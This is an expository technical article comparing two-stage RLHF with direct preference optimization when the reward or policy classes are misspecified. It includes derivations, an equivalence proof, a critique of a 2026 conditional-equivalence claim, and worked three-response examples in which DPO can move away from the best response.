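# Two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization under misspecification: what the statistical comparisons show

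## What do the two methods estimate, and what can be misspecified?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a language model to produce the kind they prefer. The standard version has two stages. A developer first fits a reward model, a function that gives every answer a numerical score, to the comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), has no separate reward model. It fits the language model directly to the comparisons with a single classification loss and does not require sampling from the model during training.

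DPO takes much less compute than two-stage RLHF, and its derivation starts from the same objective that two-stage RLHF maximizes. Under idealized conditions, the two methods provably produce the same trained model. Real models, data and people do not meet those conditions, so the methods can produce different models, in ways that depend on what each one estimates.

### Comparisons and rewards

The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. In the notation used here, x is the prompt,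 y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. The pair distribution is how often each pair of responses comes up for comparison. In the textbook version, both responses come from the model at the start of training, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model.

To get from labels to scores, both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

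P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 0, people prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The model treats the other 27% of labels, which favor B, as noise around a true ranking.

Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rewards of 101 and 100, for example, would produce the same labels as rewards of 1 and 0. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such functions also lead to the same optimal policy, so the ambiguity is harmless.

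The first stage of RLHF is then ordinary maximum likelihood. Among the reward functions that the chosen model can represent, it picks the one that maximizes the average of

log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, this is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### From a reward to a policy, and back

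A policy π is a rule that gives each response a probability, π(y|x); a language model is a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the starting model, usually one that a developer has already fine-tuned on good example answers. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the largest value of

V(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, so the trained policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy already produces. Beta (β in formulas) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained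 without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

If no restriction on the policy applies, this problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. Fix a prompt and maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities adding up to one, with λ as the multiplier on that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

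r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

so log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the optimal policy:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the normalizing sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down exponentially in its reward.

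In the earlier example, responses A and B have rewards 1 and 0. If the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy is (0.731, 0.269) at beta 1 and (0.881, 0.119) at beta 0.5. The policy's probability of A matches the preference probability at beta 1, but this is a coincidence of this small case. The preference probability is 0.731 at any beta because it describes people's preferences, whereas the developer chooses beta.

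DPO comes from reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt matters, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of two policies. Rafailov and colleagues replace π_opt in it with a trainable policy π and maximize the likelihood of the labels, which means minimizing the average of

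−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the DPO loss, which is the reward-model likelihood with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), in place of the reward. Gradient descent on this loss raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The winner's probability can fall, as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor.

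In the example at beta 0.5, the policy (0.881, 0.119) has implicit rewards of 0.283 for A and −0.717 for B. These differ by 1, as the true rewards do, although neither equals the true reward. With unlimited comparisons, 73.1% of which favour A, this policy minimises the DPO loss.

### Where the models can be wrong

The discussion so far has allowed every reward function and every policy, but a network of a given size, trained in a given way, can represent only some of them. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and the policy class is the set of policies that the policy model can represent. The implicit rewards of the policies in the policy class form the implicit reward class. Two-stage RLHF searches the reward class and then the policy class, while DPO searches only the policy class, which amounts to searching the implicit reward class.

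These sets are much smaller than the space of all reward functions. An unrestricted reward function has one free number for every pair of prompt and response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the implicit reward class as a surface inside that space, with no more dimensions than the policy has parameters. Reward models can be even more restricted. A linear scoring layer on top of fixed features from the language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 free numbers. The two classes also don't have to match. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

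A class is realizable if it contains its target and misspecified if it does not. That leaves room for three separate failures.

The class of reward functions that two-stage RLHF fits may not contain the true reward. If so, RLHF optimizes the policy against a reward that is wrong even with unlimited comparisons. DPO does not use this class, so this failure cannot affect it.

The policy class may lack the optimal policy, π_opt, which affects both methods because both must return a policy from the class. For DPO, the policy class contains π_opt exactly when the implicit reward class contains the true reward, up to a prompt-only term, so if π_opt is missing, DPO's reward estimate is wrong as well as its policy. Whether the class contains π_opt can also depend on beta. In the two-response example, π_opt gives A a probability of 0.731 at beta 1 and 0.881 at beta 0.5. The class of all policies that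 give no response a probability above 0.8 contains the first policy but not the second.

Finally, there may be no true reward function. The Bradley–Terry model requires log-odds to be additive. If people prefer A to B with log-odds 1, and B to C with log-odds 1, they must prefer A to C with log-odds 2, a probability of 0.881. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no reward function fits all three preferences. The mismatch around such a triangle of responses, called its "triangle-curl", measures how badly the assumption fails. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so both have this problem, and a larger network doesn't fix it.

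### What maximum likelihood finds in a wrong class

Both methods still produce an estimate when their model class is misspecified. Statisticians worked out what such estimates converge to long before language models existed. Halbert White gave the unified treatment in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) and credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with the earliest convergence results. As the data grow, the estimate converges to a definite limit, but in the words of White's abstract it "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

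Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f a candidate from the class. With enough data, the average log-likelihood of f approaches its expectation under g, which equals a constant minus KL(g ‖ f). Maximizing the likelihood therefore amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the truth. If the class contains g, the minimum is g. If it doesn't, and there is a single minimum, the estimate converges to the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from g.

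For comparison data, the "closest" reward in a class is the one that minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences between the true and fitted preference probabilities. The sum has one term for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward is the minimizer within the implicit reward class. The first stage of RLHF does the same within the reward class. The pair distribution can therefore affect which reward each method fits. If the class is realizable and the comparisons connect all the responses, this effect disappears in the limit, because the true reward has zero divergence on every pair and so minimizes the sum whatever the weights.

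A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 0, but the reward class contains only rewards of the form (t, 0, −t). This class forces the A–B and B–C gaps to be equal, while the true gaps are 2 and 0, so no t fits both. Even if the same people with the same tastes label every dataset, the maximum likelihood estimate of t depends on which pairs they compare. It is 2 if they compare only A with B, 0 if they compare only B with C, 0.80 if the comparisons are split evenly, and 1.68 if nine in ten are A–B.

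The example also separates two kinds of error. With an even split, the estimate of t scatters around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for 100 comparisons and about 0.02 for 10,000. This scatter is estimation error, which comes from having finitely many comparisons. The distance between the fitted gaps of 0.80 and the true gaps of 2 and 0 is approximation error, which more comparisons will not shrink. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) make the same split for linear rewards in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume that the best available reward function is within some distance ε of the truth at every response. Their bound for two-stage RLHF then includes a constant term that depends on ε and a term that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

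### What a wrong policy costs

An error in t is not yet a loss. What matters is how much worse the resulting policy is, and one identity converts the first into the second. Call V(π), computed with the true reward, the regularized value of π. Substitute the formula for the reward in terms of π_opt into the definition of V:

V(π) = average over π of [r − β log(π/π_ref)]
= β log Z − β · average over π of [log(π/π_opt)]
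= β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

At π = π_opt the last term vanishes, so the best possible value is β log Z, and

V(π_opt) − V(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

A policy's regularized value is lower than the optimal policy's by beta times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. With several prompts, both quantities are averaged over prompts. Since KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical policies, it also follows that the formula for π_opt gives the unique maximizer.

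The result is already known. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves it as a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue, and Shi and colleagues derive it while bounding DPO's loss. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a version for problems in which actions have random consequences. The result holds for every policy, however it was obtained, so it applies to both RLHF and DPO.

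In the earlier example with evenly spaced rewards, if beta is 1, the reference policy is uniform and the policy is unrestricted, the optimal policy is (0.787, 0.107, 0.107). The even split of comparisons gives the policy (0.606, 0.272, 0.122), which loses 0.113 of regularized value. Comparing only A with B loses 0.065. Comparing only B with C leaves the policy uniform and loses 0.474. These losses are all approximation error, and they differ because different pairs are labeled.

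The order of the two policies in the KL divergence also matters, because the average is over responses that π produces. The penalty is therefore large when π produces responses that π_opt rarely would, and smaller when π omits responses that π_opt would sometimes produce. In the two-response example at beta 1, the penalty is 0.313 for always answering A and 1.313 for always answering B.

When the policy class is restricted, the identity implies that the policy in the class with the highest regularized value is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_opt), as *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes. If RLHF has learned the true reward, its second stage searches for this policy. DPO instead minimizes the mismatch in preference probabilities over pairs of responses, with weights that depend on the dataset. Both criteria reach zero at π_opt if the class contains it.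 Otherwise they can rank the policies in the class differently, and only the KL divergence is guaranteed to rank them by regularized value.

### Two ways to score a policy

Papers differ in how they score policies. Shi and colleagues use regularized value, because both methods were designed to maximize it and because any other score would count a bias from the penalty itself against both methods. Nika and colleagues use plain average reward under the true reward function, with no penalty, and measure how far a policy falls short of the highest average reward any policy could reach. Gopalan and colleagues also use plain average reward when they show that DPO can leave a policy worse than the reference.

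The two scores can disagree about which policy is better, even with only two responses:

| Policy (probability of A, of B) | Average reward | Regularized value, beta 1 | Regularized value, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Optimal at beta 1 (0.731, 0.269) | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.676 |
| Optimal at beta 0.5 (0.881, 0.119) | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.717 |
| Always A (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.307 | 0.653 |

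Always answering A has the highest average reward, but at beta 1 it has the lowest regularized value in the table, below even the untrained reference policy. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise warns that, for algorithms that learn by trial and error, a very good guarantee on regularized value need not carry over to average reward. The two measures get closer as beta shrinks.

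Nika and colleagues write any policy's shortfall in average reward as its shortfall in regularized value plus a correction, D. This correction is the best average reward minus the best regularized value, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For the policy that maximizes regularized value at β = 1, D is 0.269, so its average reward is 0.269 below the best possible even though it has no shortfall in regularized value. D differs between policies, so it does not simply cancel in a comparison of an RLHF policy with a DPO policy.

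*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses a hybrid measure. It takes π_opt as the benchmark but counts only the unregularized cost, on the grounds that this is what people care about in many practical settings. By that measure a policy can beat π_opt, as the policy that always answers A does here.

If a policy's average reward is below the reference policy's, its regularized value is also lower, because the penalty is zero for the reference and positive for every other policy. The failure that Gopalan and colleagues demonstrate is therefore a failure on both scores. But a policy can have a lower regularized value than the reference without having a lower average reward, as the last row of the table shows at beta 1. If no reward function reproduces people's preferences, there is no true reward to average, so neither score is defined until someone specifies a replacement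 for that reward.

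## When do RLHF and DPO return the same policy?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to return the same policy, and so tie on every score, when the reward class equals DPO's implicit reward class, ignoring terms that depend only on the prompt. The guarantee also requires both methods to use the same comparisons, reference policy and beta, and to optimize exactly.

### The proof

RLHF's first stage maximizes the likelihood of the labels over the reward class, and DPO maximizes the same likelihood over the implicit reward class. If the classes are equal, these are the same search. Suppose for now that it has a single best answer, r̂. Since r̂ belongs to the implicit reward class, it is the implicit reward of some policy π̂ in the policy class:

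r̂(x, y) = β log(π̂(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO returns π̂ and stops there.

RLHF still has to find the policy that does best against r̂. The earlier identity for regularized value works for any reward, and π̂ is the optimal policy for r̂. For any policy π, the second-stage objective is therefore

average of c(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The average of c(x) is the same for every policy, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π̂. The policy class contains π̂, so RLHF returns it, as DPO does. The second stage of RLHF therefore recovers the policy whose implicit reward the first stage fitted.

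This proof makes no assumptions about the true reward or the number of comparisons. The result therefore holds for any number of comparisons, even when both classes are misspecified or no reward function fits people's preferences.

In the earlier example with evenly spaced rewards, with beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO return the same policy when the policy class is the one whose implicit rewards also have the form (t, 0, −t). With an even split of comparisons, both methods fit t = 0.80. If a sample of 100 comparisons gives t = 0.95 instead, both return (0.651, 0.252, 0.097) and so make the same error.

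Without the assumption of a unique solution, RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions, but two training runs can end at different ones. Suppose people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and nobody ever compares C with anything. At beta 1 with a uniform reference policy, any policy that makes A 2.72 times as likely as B minimizes the DPO loss, whether it gives C a probability of 0.21 or 0.99. Similarly, the reward model's loss doesn't depend on the score it gives C.

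A best-fitting reward may also not exist. If every label on a pair favors the same response and the class allows rewards of any size, a larger reward gap always fits better. Both methods then widen the gap until training stops, and they may stop at different gaps and return different policies.

### The published theorems

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves two versions of the equivalence, both assuming exact optimization. One of them, Theorem 2.2, sets beta to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to using a uniform reference policy. A policy's implicit reward is then the sum of its log-probabilities for the response's tokens. If the reward class consists of exactly these sums, RLHF returns the same policy as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood.

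Theorem 2.3 of Swamy and colleagues brings back the reference policy but keeps the same reward class. DPO's implicit rewards are now the policy's log-probabilities minus those of the reference policy, so the reward model and DPO may be optimized over different sets of rewards. The theorem therefore adds a realizability assumption, that the policy class contains both the policy that maximizes the DPO likelihood among all possible policies and the one that maximizes the likelihood without a reference policy. This assumption concerns what fits the dataset best, which need not be the truth. It is unnecessary if the reward class matches DPO's implicit reward class, as in the proof above.

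The original proofs also assume unique optima, for simplicity. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, drops this assumption and proves that the two methods have the same set of optima.

Shi and colleagues match the reward class to the implicit reward class. In their Proposition 6, they prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same regularized value when neither class contains its target. They state the result for unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy, but the proof only requires both methods to optimize the same objective over the same class, so it works for any dataset.

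Their Proposition 1 shows that RLHF and DPO can return the same policy even when the reward and policy classes don't match. It assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that the policy class contains π_opt, and that data are unlimited. RLHF then recovers the true reward and optimizes against it, while π_opt minimizes the DPO loss, so both methods return π_opt. The result requires unlimited data because a reward class with ten parameters and a policy class with a thousand will generally give different estimates from the same 500 comparisons, even if both classes contain their targets.

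The reward and policy classes match exactly in a model that theorists often use. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and the policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of the same features. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model and the policy then have the same optimal weights, and that neither RLHF nor DPO needs more comparisons than the other.

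For language models, it is much harder to establish that the reward and policy classes match. Developers often build a reward model from the policy's network, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. Swamy and colleagues use this design to approximate matching classes, and they still find a gap on a summarization task. But sharing a network does not make the two classes equal. The reward model scores a finished response once, whereas the implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities, and at each step the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one.

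### What a gap requires

Read backwards, the theorem gives a list of possible causes for any gap between the two methods.

The classes may differ, as they presumably did for InstructGPT, whose reward model was much smaller than its policy. The estimators may differ, for example if a developer penalizes large weights only in the reward model, or uses a different beta for each method. The data may differ too, since the best reward models, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, often learn from a wider range of comparisons than DPO datasets contain. Optimization may also fail to reach the exact maximum. Swamy and colleagues trained their reward models and standard DPO policies for one pass each through the comparisons, with a learning rate ten times higher for the reward models, and neither procedure guarantees an exact maximum. If several solutions fit equally well, the two methods may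 reach different ones.

Any correct explanation of a difference between RLHF and DPO must involve at least one of these. For example, the fact that RLHF trains on the policy's own responses is not enough by itself, because with matching classes and exact optimization, sampling those responses is just a slow way to compute π̂.

### Can a reward model add information?

The theorem makes the reward model look like a detour. An argument from information theory suggests that the detour can only do harm. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. In RLHF, preferences influence the labels, the labels determine the reward model, and the reward model determines the policy, so

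I(preferences; policy) ≤ I(preferences; reward model) ≤ I(preferences; labels),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Sampling more responses and scoring them with the reward model doesn't change this, because those scores depend on people's preferences only through the original labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that the reward model may also draw on the language model it started from, but DPO has access to that model as well.

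This is correct, but it does not show that DPO is at least as good as RLHF. DPO also turns labels into a policy, so the same upper limit applies to it, and it may lose more information than RLHF does. Information also differs from accuracy. For example, the average of 100 noisy measurements contains no more information than the measurements themselves, but it is a much better estimate than the last measurement.

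A reward class is also an assumption about which rewards are plausible. If the assumption is right, it can reduce the number of comparisons needed, even though it adds nothing to the dataset. Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind for the gap they report, namely that good responses are easier to recognize than to produce.

The inequality also ignores how much computation training takes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares redundant samples to extra filled-in cells in a Sudoku, which make the puzzle easier even when the original cells already determine the solution. Scored samples might help training in the same way, although nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the policies in that paper.

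The two methods can also differ because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. RLHF can sample those responses, while DPO uses only the ones in its dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO therefore needs comparisons that cover everything the policy might generate. In the example where nobody compares C, suppose all scores must lie between 0 and 1. The reward model then has to give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and RLHF cannot give C a probability above 0.42. An unrestricted DPO policy can give C a probability of 0.99 without lowering the likelihood. The equivalence theorem does not cover this case, because limiting the scores makes the reward class smaller than the implicit reward class.

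The argument also stops applying when the developer adds information that the original dataset lacks, either by training the reward model on additional comparisons or by asking people to label new responses.

### Does DPO assume that the optimal policy favors the winner?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition. In their view, DPO's derivation assumes that the optimal policy gives the winner of each pair a higher probability than the loser. From the formula for π_opt,

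log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_opt(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

The condition fails if the reference policy favors the loser so strongly that the reward difference, divided by beta, is too small to offset this. They claim in Theorem 3.5 that RLHF and DPO optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the dataset. They report that it fails for 45.5% of pairs in a standard dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and beta at 0.1.

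The derivation does not need this condition, because it replaces a difference of rewards with a difference of log-ratios, and the two are equal whichever response the policy favors. The Bradley–Terry model requires the response that people usually prefer to have the higher reward, but it places no requirement on the policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid either way, but say the condition is needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

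That claim fails in a two-response example. Let A and B have rewards 1 and 0, let beta be 1, and let the reference policy be (0.1, 0.9). The optimal policy is (0.232, 0.768), which still favors B even though A has the higher reward, so the condition is not met. People choose A 73.1% of the time, and with unlimited comparisons the DPO loss is smallest when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1. The optimal policy has that difference, so DPO and RLHF return the same policy.

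The proof treats the labels incorrectly. Yang and colleagues start from the optimal policy, shift probability from the losing response to the winning one, and show that the DPO loss falls. This step is valid only if every label on the pair favors the same response. In the example, widening the implicit reward gap from 1 to 2 cuts the loss from 0.313 to 0.127 on comparisons that A won, but raises it from 1.313 to 2.127 on the 27% that B won. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665. If the labels are one-sided, the same shift lowers the loss even when the condition holds. DPO would then never match RLHF, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

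Many datasets have only one label per pair, so one-sided labels occur in practice, and DPO may then widen the gap far beyond the true one. A reward model from a matching class, fitted to the same labels, does exactly the same. Yang and colleagues compare the policy that DPO fits to such labels with the policy that RLHF would find if it already had the true reward. The difference is estimation error, which RLHF also has when it learns its reward from labels.

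Yang and colleagues' underlying concern is policies that favor the winner more than the reference policy does but still give the loser a higher probability. RLHF returns one such policy, (0.232, 0.768), when it has the true reward. They accept that RLHF can produce such policies, and in that case describe them as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. So they want a property that the RLHF optimum also lacks. Their proposed method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for favoring winners. Lowering beta can have a similar effect. In the example, both RLHF and DPO favor A once beta is below 0.455.

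It is also doubtful that a good language model should have this property. In the 45.5% measurement, the reward difference divided by beta averages 0.20, while the reference policy's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.69. Length alone can produce differences that large. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by 0.5 on average, 100 extra tokens lower it by 50. An excellent long answer can therefore be far less probable than a mediocre short one, even under a good model.

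CPO may still be useful when the reference policy is poor. Yang and colleagues deliberately weakened one by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% of the dataset. Starting from that model, DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.2% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and CPO reached 27.6%. This is evidence that CPO's added term helps after a bad start, but it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF return different policies, because the experiment did not include two-stage RLHF.

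## What does DPO learn when the policy class is too small?

Two-stage RLHF has an advantage over DPO when the policy class lacks the optimal policy but the reward class contains the true reward. With unlimited comparisons that connect all the responses, RLHF's first stage recovers the true reward, and its second stage finds the policy in the class with the highest regularized value. DPO returns the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. That policy can be worse than RLHF's, and sometimes worse than the reference policy. Its quality depends largely on which pairs of responses people compared.

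### What each method searches for

DPO fits the true reward as closely as the implicit reward class allows, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 and describe it as a projection onto the surface of implicit rewards. DPO picks the point on that surface nearest to the true reward, and the pair distribution determines the distance measure. If the true reward lies off the surface, changing the pair distribution generally changes the nearest point.

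RLHF with the true reward does not depend on the pair distribution. If the policy class contains the reference policy, then RLHF with the true reward, unlike DPO, is also guaranteed not to lower the average reward, because any policy with a lower average reward than the reference also has a lower regularized value.

RLHF has this guarantee because its first stage fits the true reward, not because it has two stages. If RLHF used DPO's implicit reward class, its first stage would fit the same wrong reward as DPO, and by the equivalence theorem both methods would return the same policy.

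### A case where DPO never leaves the reference policy

Shi and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class lacks π_opt, RLHF's regularized value is at least as high as DPO's, and in some problems it is strictly higher. The first claim follows almost immediately, because RLHF returns the best policy in the class and DPO's policy is also in the class. They prove the second claim by constructing an example.

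There are three responses. A and B both have reward r, and C has reward 0. The policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and C's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. With a uniform reference policy, every policy in the class then has probabilities proportional to

(e^t, e^(−t), 1)

for some number t. Raising A relative to C lowers B relative to C by the same factor. The optimal policy would raise both, and no value of t does that.

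Both responses in each comparison come from the uniform reference policy, so people compare all three pairs equally often. The labels for A against B split evenly, which favors t = 0. The labels for A against C favor a positive t, and those for B against C favor a negative t by the same amount. DPO therefore stays at t = 0, the reference policy, for any beta and however large r is.

RLHF can do better than DPO by concentrating on one good response. With r = 1 and beta = 0.1, its best policy has t close to 10 or −10, so it almost always gives the same answer, either A or B. Either policy has a regularized value of 0.890, compared with 0.667 for DPO. The unrestricted optimum, which splits its probability almost evenly between A and B, reaches 0.959.

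The gap disappears once the penalty weight beta is above r/3, because the reference policy is then also the best policy in the class and the two methods tie. The gap also depends on the comparisons being balanced. If people compared only A with C, DPO would fit βt = 1, which at beta 0.1 means t = 10, and its policy would be almost identical to RLHF's. Sampling fresh pairs from the current policy does not always close the gap. In Proposition 4 of Shi and colleagues, a numerical example with the same features, it leaves DPO at the same suboptimal policy.

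Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward and that DPO merely fails to improve in it. When they break the symmetry, DPO does worse.

### A case where DPO moves the wrong way

If the policy class and uniform reference policy stay the same but A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, B becomes the best response. (The original proof uses 2, 3 and 1, which give the same preferences.) The policy's implicit rewards are βt for A, −βt for B and 0 for C, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. A and B can't both have a higher implicit reward than C, but both have a higher true reward, so again no value of t reproduces the true reward.

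RLHF's answer is easy to work out when beta is large, because the penalty then keeps t small. To first order, the average reward is 1 − t/3, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about t²/3. The regularized value is therefore about

1 − t/3 − βt²/3,

which is largest at βt = −0.5. A negative t raises B and lowers A, as it should. The approximation gets worse as beta shrinks. The exact optimum is −0.53 at beta 10 and −1.00 at beta 1.

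DPO has to match three reward gaps with one number:

| Pair | True gap | Fitted gap | βt that fits this pair exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 2βt | −0.5 |
| A over C | 1 | βt | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | −βt | −2 |

Each of the three pairs is best fit by a different value of βt, and DPO's estimate is a compromise weighted by how often each pair appears. If people compare only A with C, DPO fits βt = 1. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the loss is smallest where σ(2βt) + σ(βt) = 0.694, which gives βt = −0.43. DPO's estimate of βt is the same for every β, because the loss depends on t only through βt.

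At t = 0, the policy predicts a 50% preference on every pair, and the direction flips when the upward and downward forces on βt balance there. People prefer A to C 73.1% of the time, so each A–C comparison pushes βt up with a force of 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. Each A–B comparison pushes it down with a force of 2 × 0.231 = 0.462, doubled because the fitted gap changes twice as fast, and each B–C comparison pushes it down with a force of 0.381. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, the forces balance when there are (0.462 + 0.381)/0.231 = 3.65 times as many A–C comparisons as A–B comparisons. DPO therefore moves the wrong way when A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the dataset.

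The cost is clearer at beta 1, where the policies can move further from the reference:

| Method and comparisons | βt | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.419 | 1.154 |
| DPO, only A–B | −0.50 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 1.199 | 1.121 |
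| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| DPO, A–C ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.472, 0.212, 0.316 | 0.896 | 0.844 |
| DPO, only A–C | 1.00 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.579 |

With the ten-to-one dataset, the best response becomes the least likely one, and DPO's policy is worse than the reference policy on both scores. The same reversal happens on a smaller scale at beta 10, where comparing only A with C lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.968.

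The usual explanations for poor results don't apply to the ten-to-one case. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are unlimited comparisons of every pair, the optimization is exact, and the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. As Gopalan and colleagues point out, good coverage of the possible responses is therefore not enough to make DPO reliable. DPO is well known to lower the probability of winning responses along with that of losing ones, but in this example it goes further, making the best response less likely and the second-best more likely.

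A reward model without the restriction would recover the true reward from the ten-to-one dataset, because the comparisons still connect all three responses. RLHF would then move in the right direction. But if people compared only A with C, no reward model could learn anything about B, and RLHF would lose its guarantee too. A fair test of RLHF against DPO therefore needs a dataset with at least some comparisons involving B. With only a few, the reward model's estimate for B would be noisy in practice.

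### Which pairs make DPO agree with RLHF

With all pairs compared equally, DPO's −0.43 is close to RLHF's large-beta answer of −0.5. They are close because RLHF's second stage amounts to a least-squares fit of the true reward near the reference policy, and DPO performs almost the same fit if its pairs come from that policy.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number t, with t = 0 at the reference policy. Let g(y) be the rate at which the log-probability of response y changes as t increases from zero. In the example, g is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. For small t, the regularized value is approximately

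average reward of π_ref + t · Cov(r, g) − (β/2) · t² · Var(g),

where responses in the covariance and variance come from the reference policy. This is largest at

βt = Cov(r, g)/Var(g),

which is the slope in a least-squares regression of the reward on g. In the example the covariance is −1/3 and the variance is 2/3, so the slope is −0.5.

Now consider DPO. For small t, the implicit reward is approximately βt · g(y). Replace DPO's logistic loss with the squared error between true and fitted reward gaps, and draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy. The average loss is then

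average of [(r(y) − r(y′)) − βt(g(y) − g(y′))]² = 2 · Var(r − βt · g).

The value of βt that minimizes this variance is again Cov(r, g)/Var(g). The DPO projection and the RLHF solution are the same.

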